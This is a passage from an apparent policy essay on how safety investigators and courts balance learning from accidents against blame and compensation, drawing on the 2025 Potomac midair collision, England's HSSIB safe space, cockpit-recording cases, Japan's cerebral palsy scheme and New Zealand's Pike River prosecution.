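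The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that a warning could have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA. The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over in 1976 as a neutral party.

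A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake can send NASA a description of it. NASA's analysts may phone to ask for details. They then remove everything that could identify the person and return the part of the form with the person's name, stamped with the date. They warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

Reporting does not give immunity. Suppose a pilot climbs through her assigned altitude and sends NASA a report four days later. The FAA sees the error on radar and opens a case. It may not use her report against her, but it can still find that she broke the rules and put that on her record. If she shows the stamped slip, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that:

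- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA passes reports about accidents or crimes to the board or the Justice Department with the names still attached. The protection therefore covers honest mistakes that did little harm, which would otherwise stay hidden.

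Voluntary incident reports are useful for explaining how a mistake happened but poor for measuring how often it happens, because a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to file one than a pilot who merely noticed something odd.

### Do airlines learn from accidents?

The board has for years reported that recipients accept about 80 per cent of its recommendations. That is high for an agency that cannot enforce them, but the board itself decides what counts as acceptable. It also gives every recommendation equal weight, so an airline that rewrites a checklist counts as much as a regulator that orders new equipment for thousands of aircraft. Some recipients also take a decade or more to act.

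A better test of learning is whether accidents become rarer. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan's *Learning from Complexity* (2002) examined accidents and incidents at US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents had widely varied causes later had fewer accidents than airlines whose accidents had similar causes. They argue that varied causes make managers look harder for what went wrong, instead of settling on a simple answer such as pilot error. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Generalist airlines, which have a broader range of operations, learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology.

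For *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. In earlier experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had found that people who knew about past near misses took more risks than people who did not, apparently because they saw a lucky escape as evidence that the system worked.

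Both studies have to rule out chance. An airline that normally has two incidents a year and happens to have five will probably have fewer the next year, even if it changes nothing. This is less of a problem for Haunschild and Sullivan's main result, which depends on the variety of causes rather than the number of incidents. Chance also doesn't obviously explain why airlines would improve after alarming near misses but not after less alarming ones.

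Neither study isolates the board's contribution. After a crash, an airline also faces lawsuits, bad publicity, new FAA orders and the grief of its staff, and any of these could make it more careful. The finding that airlines learn from each other's accidents fits the board's purpose best, since the board's published reports are one of the main ways an airline finds out what went wrong at a competitor.

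The fall in aviation deaths is also hard to attribute to accident investigation alone. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in a 2024 paper that one airline passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 from 1968 to 1977. Over those decades, engines became far more reliable, pilots began training in realistic simulators, and airliners gained equipment that warns of mountains and other aircraft. Airlines also had strong commercial reasons to prevent crashes.

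Safety boards contributed to some of these changes. In 1978, a United crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while working on a landing-gear problem. The NTSB afterward pressed airlines to train crews to share information and challenge the captain, and such training is now standard. But nearly every country with a large airline industry follows Annex 13, so researchers have no comparable group of countries without safety boards.

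The same board also investigates serious road crashes in the United States, which allows a rough comparison with aviation. Road deaths there still exceed 35,000 a year. In 2013 the board recommended that states lower the drink-driving limit from 0.08 to 0.05 per cent blood alcohol. Utah did so at the end of 2018, but most states still set the limit at 0.08. A few dozen large airlines under one federal regulator can change their practices far more easily than fifty state legislatures and more than 200 million drivers.

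### Warnings before the Washington collision

Army helicopters often flew past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport on Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River's east bank. The path crossed beneath the approach to Runway 33, a secondary runway, and the route's design did not separate helicopters from landing planes. Controllers often relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

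The board itself had recommended the helicopter route chart in 1986, after controllers cleared an airliner and a helicopter to take off on conflicting paths at the airport. The FAA published the chart, which would count as a success in the board's acceptance figures. The FAA's own rules required it to review the chart every year, but according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), it could produce no record of any review.

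After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a working group of controllers at the airport's tower proposed moving Route 4 away from the Runway 33 approach. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no documents about the request or any reply. In 2022 the group proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the chart, including the site of the later collision. The FAA's chart office refused because the term "hotspot" applied only to risks on the ground.

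The FAA also had data showing that commercial planes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, announced the figure in March 2025. FlightGlobal quotes her as saying that the FAA could have used the data "any time".

The number overstates the danger somewhat, since it includes many encounters in which the pilots could see each other and passed as planned. But in 85 cases, about 26 a year, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. A search of NASA's reporting system for close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport found only 33 reports in 36 years. The database holds only some of the reports NASA receives, and the definitions differ, but the gap is too wide for these to explain all of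 it. The Army's near-miss records for October 2019 to February 2025 included no events near the airport.

Other evidence was reassuring. The FAA tracks how often the collision-avoidance system on airliners orders a pilot to climb or descend. Near the airport this happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system does not give these orders to a descending plane below 900 feet, because it would raise too many false alarms, so the measure excluded the low altitudes where Route 4 passed under the approach. The regional airline operating the American flight also told investigators that it had not identified a raised risk of collision with helicopters there, and the pilots' and controllers' unions gave similar answers.

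Thousands of helicopters had passed close to planes without an accident, and controllers and pilots came to see this as normal. Madsen and his colleagues found that airlines do not learn from near misses of this kind.

### What the board found

On the night of the collision, the jet was approaching from the south when the controller asked its crew to switch to Runway 33, which meant circling across the river. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception cut the word "circling" from the message. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he could see the jet and asked for visual separation. The board concluded that he had not positively identified it among the lights of several planes.

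About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone button at that moment, for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, over a stretch of river where helicopters were supposed to stay below 200 feet. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

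A lawsuit over these events would naturally focus on the pilots and the controller, as the government's admission of liability did. In December 2025 the Justice Department conceded, in a case brought by a victim's family, that the helicopter crew had failed to watch for the jet and that the controller had broken procedure. The admission helps families recover damages, but it does not explain why the route was there.

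The board adopted its report in January 2026. In its statement of the probable cause, it first said that the FAA had placed the route too close to the approach, had failed to review the route and had failed to act on warnings. It later listed the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the tower's heavy workload and the Army's failure to teach pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

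The investigation also ruled out some popular explanations. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that neither crew was likely to have been tired and that the tower had enough staff that night. One controller handled both planes and helicopters because the supervisor had kept the two jobs combined, although other staff were available. Hiring more controllers might be sensible, but it would not have corrected that decision.

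The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. One of the most important concerns ADS-B, a technology that lets aircraft broadcast their position. Aircraft near busy airports already have to transmit this signal (ADS-B Out), but they do not have to carry ADS-B In, which receives it and shows pilots the traffic around them. In the board's simulation, a system using ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received, which consisted only of the words "Traffic, traffic".

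The board had been asking for wider use of ADS-B In for years. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, it recommended the equipment for air tours in busy areas. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that existing requirements were adequate and that it would not add more. The recommendation would not have covered the American jet, which was not an air tour, but the refusal shows that the board can do little when a regulator disagrees with it.

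### What changed afterwards

On 11 March 2025 the board urged the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever planes were using Runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. Three days later, before the board had issued its final report or a court had decided who was at fault, the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether. The board rated this response as exceeding its recommendation.

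Equipment has taken much longer, because thousands of aircraft owners would have to pay for it and the armed forces want to hide some flights. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10, according to Transportation Today's *House approves legislation addressing 2025 midair collision*. The board had objected to the original House version because it did not fully adopt several recommendations, including the requirement for ADS-B In. In July 2026, the board publicly urged the two chambers to settle their differences (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*).

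Lawmakers announced a deal on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026. According to *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026), aircraft already required to transmit their position would have to carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The FAA would have to review helicopter routes across the country, and the Pentagon could no longer use its exemption for sensitive missions to hide routine or training flights. Government auditors would check how the armed forces use the remaining exemption, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

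The deal was not yet law. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that leaders expected to include it in a large year-end package, possibly a government funding bill, and that a vote was likely that week. Victims' families had repeatedly gone to the Capitol to lobby for it. If the package passes, the deadline for aircraft owners to install the equipment will be almost seven years after the collision.

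## Does learning have to be kept apart from claims and blame?

Safety boards keep their conclusions out of court, and some also refuse to hand over what witnesses told them. They reason that people admit mistakes only when nobody can use the admission against them. Patients' groups reply that this secrecy hides the truth from the people who were hurt. Fair evidence supports protecting interviews and opinions, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. The case for protecting recordings, data and equipment is weaker. Hospitals in the United States and Japan learn a good deal from compensation claims, so investigators cut off from claims would lose useful information.

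### Why a witness might stay silent

Suppose investigators ask the nurse who followed the AI tool's low ranking of the teacher with sepsis why she did not check it. She might honestly answer that the tool was usually right, so staff had stopped checking. Every hospital with the same tool needs to know this. But the teacher's lawyer, the nurse's employer and her professional regulator could all use the answer against her, so she has a reason to say she cannot remember. Protected evidence removes that reason. The term means statements or records given to safety investigators that the law keeps out of lawsuits or prosecutions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that AI developers have the same problem, because a candid incident report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps engineers.

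But the teacher wants the nurse's answer more than anyone does. How much she loses by not seeing it depends on what the staff would have said without protection. Suppose ten people know something about her case. Six would talk openly either way, two would talk only in confidence, and two would never talk. Protection gives investigators eight accounts instead of six. The teacher loses access to the six accounts that people would have given openly, though her lawyer may be able to question those people directly. She loses nothing from the two who would talk only in confidence, because without protection their accounts would not exist. Nobody has measured these proportions in health care.

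The closest thing to a measurement comes from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 that kept air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control company. The law also made it an offence not to report, which probably explains part of the increase.

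### England's safe space

In 2016 the Department of Health argued that staff needed more confidence that what they told investigators would not be used unfairly. In 2017 the government set up a health care investigation branch modelled on transport safety boards. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced it in October 2023, with legal powers and a statutory "safe space" for witnesses.

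Under the *Health and Care Act 2022*, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates incidents that may affect patient safety, in public or private health care. It may not assess blame or liability, or whether a regulator should act against anyone. Its investigators can enter hospitals, copy documents, seize equipment and summon witnesses. Witnesses commit an offence if they refuse to comply without a reasonable excuse or knowingly give false information, but they may withhold anything that might incriminate them.

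In return, HSSIB must keep almost everything it holds about an incident confidential, and employees who leak it commit an offence. Its reports cannot name the staff involved without their consent. Civil and criminal courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators cannot admit the reports as evidence unless the High Court allows it.

The main exceptions are narrow. The chief investigator may pass material to someone who can deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone else who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm of deterring future witnesses and holding back safety improvements. The Act lists no exception for evidence of an ordinary past crime, but ministers can add exceptions by regulation.

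The best evidence for the safe space comes from HSSIB itself. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, described a "culture of fear" in the health service. She said people had lost their jobs after raising concerns, and that temporary staff and staff from ethnic minorities found it hardest to speak up. Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two-fifths of health service staff said they did not feel safe to speak up.

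Fear of blame also changes how staff treat patients. National guidance tells mental health staff not to use scoring tools to predict self-harm, but HSSIB found them in use everywhere it looked. This was partly because staff could not continue in the hospitals' software without entering a score, and partly because they feared that a coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, would ask why they had not used the tool. Staff might not have admitted that fear to someone who could discipline them.

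This evidence shows that staff are afraid, but not how far the safe space solves that problem. Benneyworth said that trust was growing and that hospitals now invite her investigators in, but she has an interest in defending her organisation's powers. The Act requires the health secretary to review, by the end of September 2027, how well HSSIB investigates.

### What families cannot see

AvMA, a charity for people harmed by medical care, objected to the safe space early on. Its *HSSIB briefing* (2017) argued that families could not correct false evidence they were not allowed to see, so investigations would be worse and less would be learned. It also warned that some families would not get the compensation they needed, because specialist lawyers said such evidence could make a case possible.

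Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a blog post by a claimants' lawyer, describes a mother who raised serious concerns about the care she received when her son was born. Investigators wrote a report but refused to show her the staff interviews or the experts' opinions behind it. She complained to the data protection regulator, which decided the data belonged to the staff. The lawyer asks how parents can know that staff told the truth or that the experts considered every relevant fact.

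His questions are fair, but he is wrong to blame the 2022 Act for the kind of refusal she received. The regulator ruled under data protection law, and the safe space did not take effect until October 2023. HSSIB is now the only English safety investigator with this protection. Investigations of individual births moved to a unit hosted by the care regulator, and that unit does not have it.

Reformers could have chosen a more open model. The expert group that advised on the first investigation branch recommended sharing all relevant information with families, according to AvMA's *Select committee scrutinises 'safe space' proposals*. In 2017 the government did drop a plan to extend the safe space to hospitals' investigations of their own mistakes, as AvMA's *Partial victory for openness as 'safe space' dropped for now* reports. Dropping it was sensible, because a hospital investigating itself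 has its own reasons to withhold information.

Ministers first intended to let coroners see HSSIB's evidence. MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, published by an organisation that defends doctors, describes a campaign against that exemption. The final Act does not contain it, so a coroner has to apply to the High Court like anyone else.

Families still have some role. HSSIB must publish how it will involve them, and must show a draft report to anyone the report might harm. It can choose to show the draft to the family too. Hospitals still carry out their own investigations and have a legal duty to tell patients about serious harm. Some bereaved relatives also support the model. James Titcombe, who became a safety campaigner after his baby son died in hospital, says HSSIB's independence is fundamental to families' confidence in it.

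### The plan to merge investigator and regulator

In July 2025 a government review led by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and care homes in England and can prosecute them. Ministers put the plan in a bill in May 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care argued in *Health Bill* (2026) that the merger would reduce duplication and that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator. The minister, Karin Smyth, told MPs that isolation had undermined HSSIB and that the safe space would survive inside a separate unit of the CQC (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 59*, 2026).

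The argument about duplication was weak. Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB had made only 39 recommendations in almost three years, all to national bodies, so abolishing it would not reduce hospitals' workload. She also worried that the bill's wording could let anyone working at the CQC see protected evidence. The government insisted it would not, but she said witnesses might stop trusting investigators who shared even an email address with the regulator.

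The CQC also had doubts. It told a parliamentary committee that its regulators might apply to the High Court for evidence while its investigators opposed the application, Patient Safety Learning reported. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* quotes the CQC's admission that it had not yet found an arrangement that could "completely resolve this conflict".

HSSIB sometimes finds that regulation contributed to harm. Even with a perfect safe space, it would have struggled to criticise the CQC freely as one of the CQC's departments. Congress took the NTSB out of the transportation department for much the same reason.

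Ministers dropped the merger in October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its account of the bill, which now preserves HSSIB's current legal status.

### What courts release after air crashes

Judges have had to decide which parts of an air crash investigation other people may use, and they have treated recordings differently from interviews.

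In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in southern England, killing 11 people. The pilot survived and talked to accident investigators. Police who were considering a prosecution asked the High Court for the investigators' evidence. In *Chief Constable of Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport* (2016), the court gave them film from cockpit cameras, which could not be replaced, but refused them the pilot's interviews and the results of the investigators' tests after the crash. The judges thought that releasing the interviews would discourage people from being candid in future investigations. Police could commission new tests. A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019.

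Canadian courts went further and ordered the release of a cockpit voice recording for use in a lawsuit. In March 2015 an Air Canada plane hit the ground short of the runway at Halifax in a snowstorm, and injured passengers sued the airline, the manufacturer Airbus and others. Canada's safety board refused to release the recording, which Canadian law protects. The pilots could not remember some of what had happened, and the judge who listened to it found that it would fill important gaps. In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v Carroll-Byrne* (2022), a majority of the Supreme Court upheld his order to release it to the parties in confidence.

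The board feared that pilots would talk less freely in the cockpit. That effect seems unlikely to be large, because pilots have to talk to each other to fly the plane safely. A witness who refuses an interview or says very little faces no such danger. Pilots do have a strong privacy interest in what may be a colleague's last words, and courts can respect that interest by limiting who hears them. In the United States, the NTSB publishes a written transcript, and a judge may let the parties to a lawsuit hear the audio only if they need it for a fair trial.

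Courts do not always release recordings. The coroner examining the Shoreham deaths also asked for the cockpit film, but the High Court refused in 2022 because there was no credible evidence that the safety investigation had been flawed.

### Sharing the same physical evidence

A safety team and a police or legal team can use the same wreckage, records and recordings without sharing what witnesses told them. Each team does its own interviews, under its own rules. If the teacher's case had happened in England, HSSIB could copy the triage tool's logs and leave the originals with the hospital. Her lawyer could then ask the hospital for the same logs, and the nurse's interview with HSSIB would stay confidential. HSSIB's *Sharing information* indicates that other organisations can use their own powers to obtain original records.

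A single physical object is harder to share than a log. If HSSIB seizes a faulty infusion pump, English law stops other public bodies from using their ordinary powers to take it from HSSIB. HSSIB and the regulators must cooperate on practical arrangements when they investigate the same incident, but the Act does not place this duty on the police or coroners. They would need HSSIB's agreement or a High Court order to get the pump.

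European aviation law deals with this more directly. A 2010 regulation lets a prosecutor send an official to accompany a flight recorder to the laboratory. Safety investigators normally need the prosecutor's agreement before a test that could alter or destroy evidence, but can go ahead if they have not received it within two weeks. Safety and criminal authorities must also agree in advance how they will work together, to avoid disputes over custody at the crash site.

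### What hospitals learn from lawsuits

American hospitals seem able to learn from malpractice claims. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA (not the Schwartz who reviewed the older studies of deterrence), ran a national survey of more than 400 hospital staff responsible for managing risk and patient safety, and conducted 35 detailed interviews. Over 95 per cent of the hospitals in her study used information from lawsuits in their safety work, according to UCLA's summary, and staff overwhelmingly reported that it had helped them find and deal with errors.

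Lawsuits can alert hospitals to mistakes that their own reporting systems miss. Hospitals require staff to report mistakes, but doctors and nurses report only some of them, and they often never learn of a missed diagnosis because the patient becomes ill months later and goes elsewhere. If that patient sues, the hospital finds out about the case. A lawsuit also produces sworn testimony and opinions from outside experts, so the file on one claim can be much more detailed than an internal incident form. A hospital can also learn from a group of claims by noticing that many involve the same department or procedure.

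Schwartz also found that hospitals had become more open about errors even though patients could still sue, but she attributed part of that openness to confidentiality laws that protect internal discussions of error. American hospitals can therefore discuss mistakes in private and still learn from claims. Her study does not show what would happen if plaintiffs could read the notes of those discussions.

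Her survey is also limited because it reached the people who manage risk and safety, who may think better of their own systems than nurses do. Its finding that hospitals use claims is therefore more reliable than its finding that their staff feel able to talk.

Telling patients about errors may not lead to more lawsuits either. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation where the care had been poor. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in part of the same period, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the programme.

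### Japan explains every case it pays for

Japan combines compensation and learning in a single scheme. Since January 2009 it has paid families of children with severe cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, when the condition is linked to birth. According to *Relevant Obstetric Factors for Cerebral Palsy*, the country was short of young obstetricians, reportedly because of harsh working conditions and a growing number of disputes with patients. The scheme pays 30 million yen in instalments without requiring proof of fault, and more than 99 per cent of birth facilities take part.

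In Japan's scheme, a review committee first decides whether the child qualifies. A second committee of obstetricians, paediatricians, midwives and lawyers then works out what probably caused the child's condition and sends its report to both the family and the hospital. A third committee studies the reports together and publishes advice on preventing similar cases. The family can still sue, although the scheme adjusts its payment if the hospital pays damages. Japan therefore routinely gives potential plaintiffs an expert account of what went wrong, which a strict separation of learning from claims would not allow.

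Obstetric lawsuits still fell after the scheme began. Obstetrics accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of medical lawsuits filed in Japan between 2004 and 2008, and about 7 per cent after the scheme began, according to *Risk factors for cerebral palsy in neonates due to placental abruption*. *Characteristics and trends of medical malpractice claims in Japan*, which covered 13,340 cases closed between 2006 and 2021, found that claims were falling in most specialties. But a general decline would not have reduced obstetrics' share, so something else also reduced lawsuits in that field. The scheme is a likely cause, since it gave families both money and an explanation. Without a comparison group, though, nobody can separate the effects of the money and the explanation from each other or from those of other changes in obstetrics.

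The scheme's effect on recurrence is unknown. Researchers have used its files to look for warning signs. *Fetal heart rate evolution patterns in cerebral palsy* traced how babies' heart rates changed before umbilical cord problems. Other researchers found that when the placenta had separated too early, babies who developed cerebral palsy had more acidic cord blood than those who did not. Doctors can use such findings, but these studies do not measure whether fewer babies are now injured. Counting payments would not show this either, because officials loosened the eligibility rules in 2015 and 2022. Many cases of cerebral palsy also begin before labour, so better care during birth would not prevent them.

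### Warnings from New Zealand's claims

New Zealand's 2001 Act requires ACC to warn the authority responsible for patient safety if claims for treatment injuries suggest a risk to the public. ACC can look for patterns across the whole country rather than in a single hospital.

Surgeons implant surgical mesh to support weakened tissue. Some women suffered severe pain and other complications, and ACC had paid for such injuries for years. It published a review of nine years of mesh claims in 2015, after two patients had petitioned Parliament for an inquiry. The medicines regulator restricted some uses of mesh at the end of 2017, shortly after Australia did. The claims documented the harm, but pressure from patients and Australia's restrictions seem to have done more to bring about the decision to restrict mesh.

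Claims are a mostly accurate but incomplete source of warnings. Davis and colleagues judged that 176 (82 per cent) of the 214 Auckland claims from 1995 that they could assess involved a real injury from health care. But so few injured patients claimed that a dangerous practice could hurt many people before anyone saw two similar claims, and a missed diagnosis in an older patient was unlikely to lead to a claim at all.

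### What to protect, and from whom

HSSIB describes witnesses who fear losing their jobs, professional licences or colleagues' goodwill. Few would have to pay damages themselves, because the health service pays them on behalf of its staff. Replacing lawsuits with a no-fault fund would therefore not make people talk freely. Protection for what they say has to apply to employers and professional regulators as well as civil courts.

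The evidence favours narrow protection. What people tell safety investigators, and the opinions investigators exchange while they work, should stay out of claims and disciplinary cases unless a court finds a strong reason to release them. Recordings, computer logs, test data and equipment should be available to the injured person and to the authorities, with limits for privacy. English law protects more than this, because it covers whatever HSSIB holds. Information from claims can safely be passed to investigators, and the American and New Zealand experience suggests that investigators lose a lot without it.

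It is less certain that families should also receive the investigators' finished explanation in a form they can use in court. Japan's experience suggests that this can be done without causing a surge in lawsuits, but few people sue doctors there. Lawyers in the United States would probably attach such reports to their complaints, and knowing this could make experts more guarded when they write them.

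## Who is held to account when payment does not depend on fault?

New Zealanders gave up the right to sue over most injuries, but they can still complain about a doctor, and the state can still discipline that doctor or prosecute an unsafe employer. The Woodhouse commissioners expected such penalties to deter carelessness better than damages do. The evidence partly supports them, since penalties seem to reduce injuries where inspectors visit workplaces and impose them. But injured people depend on officials to act, and after an explosion killed 29 coal miners, officials dropped the case against the mine's chief executive in exchange for money. European penalties for AI could be large, but American penalties written specifically for AI developers are tiny compared with the harms they are meant to prevent.

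### Complaints about care

Patients who want someone held to account for poor treatment can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent official. Parliament created the post in 1994 after an inquiry into the cervical research at the Auckland hospital, and a code of patients' rights followed in 1996. The commissioner can find that a doctor or hospital breached the code, publish the finding, and recommend an apology, retraining or a change in procedure, but cannot award money.

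In the most serious cases, the commissioner refers the matter to a separate prosecutor, the Director of Proceedings, who decides whether to bring a charge before the Health Practitioners Disciplinary Tribunal. The tribunal can censure clinicians, fine them up to $30,000, and suspend or cancel their registration. Few complaints get that far. The commissioner receives more than 3,000 a year and formally investigates only a small share of them. Patients who disagree with the outcome have no right of appeal.

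ACC would compensate the teacher with sepsis for lost income. The commissioner would handle her questions, and could ask the hospital why it let a busy nurse rely on the tool's ranking. But the code binds health service providers, so it probably would not apply to the vendor, and almost certainly not to the AI developer.

Marie Bismark, a doctor and lawyer, and several colleagues studied what injured patients asked the commissioner for. In a 2006 paper in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, they reported that about half wanted something done to stop the same harm happening to others, and about 40 per cent wanted better communication, usually an explanation. Only a small minority wanted money or punishment for the clinician. These patients could already claim compensation from ACC, so they had less reason to ask for money than an American plaintiff would. Even so, the result suggests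 that many people want answers that a confidential settlement does not give them.

Most injured patients never complain. In a second 2006 paper, Bismark and colleagues compared complaints with the injuries that reviewers had found in hospital records from 1998. Only 3 of about 850 injuries had led to a complaint, including 2 of the 48 that were both serious and preventable. Those numbers are too small to give a precise rate, but the rate is clearly very low. The odds of a complaint were 18 times higher after a death than after a temporary injury, and much lower for older patients, Pacific patients and people in the poorest areas. Older patients also rarely claimed compensation, so a hospital that mainly harms older patients may face few complaints or claims.

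### Fines and reparation

Outside health care, the main sanction process is prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which protects customers and bystanders as well as workers. The maximum fine is $3 million, up from $500,000 under the previous law, according to *Consider impact of new work safety laws on NZ operations* by the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley.

A convicted company may also have to pay reparation, which is money a criminal court orders an offender to give the victim. Judges award it mainly for emotional harm, and since 2014 they have also been able to award it for lost earnings that ACC does not replace. Reparation therefore restores something like damages, but only for people whose injurer has been convicted. Two workers with identical injuries receive the same from ACC, but one may get tens of thousands of dollars more because the regulator chose to prosecute.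 This is hard to reconcile with the Woodhouse principle that equal losses deserve equal treatment.

Companies can insure against reparation but not against safety fines. An employer that buys insurance against fines commits an offence, and so does an insurer that offers it. The Civil Aviation Authority's fact sheet *Insurance* gives the maximum penalty as $50,000 for an individual and $250,000 for a company. The ban makes a company pay its own fine, but a company with no money still cannot pay.

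### Pike River

Methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on 19 November 2010, killing 29 men. Two others escaped. A Royal Commission reported in 2012, and its findings led Parliament to create WorkSafe New Zealand, the present safety regulator. (The prosecutions began under its predecessor, the Department of Labour.)

Prosecutors charged a drilling contractor, the mining company and its chief executive, Peter Whittall. The contractor pleaded guilty and was fined $46,800, although the judge found no link between its failings and the explosion. The company was in receivership and did not defend itself. In July 2013 the judge found that it had made "systemic and sustained" errors, fined it $760,000 and ordered it to pay $3.41 million in reparation, or $110,000 for each of the 29 families and two survivors, but the company never paid.

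Whittall was the only individual facing charges. That same month the police announced that they would not charge anyone. They lacked the evidence for manslaughter because nobody could get into the mine to establish what had set off the explosion. They had enough evidence for criminal nuisance, but thought a second prosecution was not in the public interest while WorkSafe's was under way.

Sixteen days later, WorkSafe's lawyer met Whittall's to discuss ending WorkSafe's prosecution. The prosecutors wanted a guilty plea to at least one charge. Whittall's side refused and instead offered $3.41 million to the families and survivors if WorkSafe dropped all twelve charges. The money would come from the directors' insurance, which could not lawfully pay a fine but was already paying for Whittall's defence. His lawyer wrote that the offer made economic sense only if the defence costs stopped soon.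 In effect, the insurer would give the families money it would otherwise have spent on a trial of 16 to 20 weeks.

Officials worried about the appearance of "chequebook justice" and took legal advice. On 4 December 2013 they decided to offer no evidence, and a judge dismissed the charges eight days later. In a file note, they gave as reasons the cost of a trial, the difficulty of winning and the low fine they expected. They also wrote that the company had "been held to account", although it had paid nothing, and that the Royal Commission had already produced a comprehensive report. The last reason shows a risk of separating learning from accountability, because officials treated a good explanation of the disaster as a reason not to hold a trial.

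Anna Osborne, whose husband died in the mine, and Sonya Rockhouse, whose son died there, challenged the decision. They could not bring their own prosecution because the law barred private cases once an inspector had laid charges. They lost in two courts before winning in the third. Elias, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Anna Elizabeth Osborne and Sonya Lynne Rockhouse v WorkSafe New Zealand*, declared the decision unlawful because it gave effect to a bargain to stifle a prosecution. It was unlawful even though WorkSafe had also weighed other factors, according to a summary by the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2017). By then it was too late to revive the charges, and the two women asked only for the declaration.

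The police reopened their own investigation in 2018 and have spent more than $35 million on it. On the sixteenth anniversary, in November 2026, they still had not said whether they would charge anyone, according to 1News' *'It's a disgrace': Pike River families on 16-year wait for justice* (2026).

The disaster did change the law, and the 2015 Act requires directors and chief executives to take active steps to ensure that their company is safe. A court has since convicted Tony Gibson, who ran Auckland's port when a falling container killed the stevedore Pala'amo Kalati in 2020. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the case as among the first to apply the duty to the head of a large organisation with several layers of management. The judge fined Gibson $130,000 and ordered him to pay $60,000 in costs. The High Court dismissed his appeal in March 2026.

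Parliament has since weakened the Act. The Otago Daily Times' *Health and safety overhaul clears final hurdle, Labour vows to repeal* (2026) reports that amendments passed in July 2026 reverse many of the changes made after Pike River. From April 2027, businesses with fewer than 20 workers will have to manage only critical risks, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Changes to the health and safety law*.

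WorkSafe can also lawfully accept an enforceable undertaking instead of seeking a conviction. The business makes a binding promise to spend money on safety and on the victims. WorkSafe accepted nine undertakings in 2025/26, up from three the year before. The nine were worth $3.2 million, including $1.2 million for victims, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026). WorkSafe can now accept an undertaking before laying any charge. The Act sets conditions for undertakings and rules them out for reckless conduct, the most serious offence, so they are not private bargains like Whittall's. But a company with money can still avoid a conviction that a poorer one would receive.

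### Whakaari

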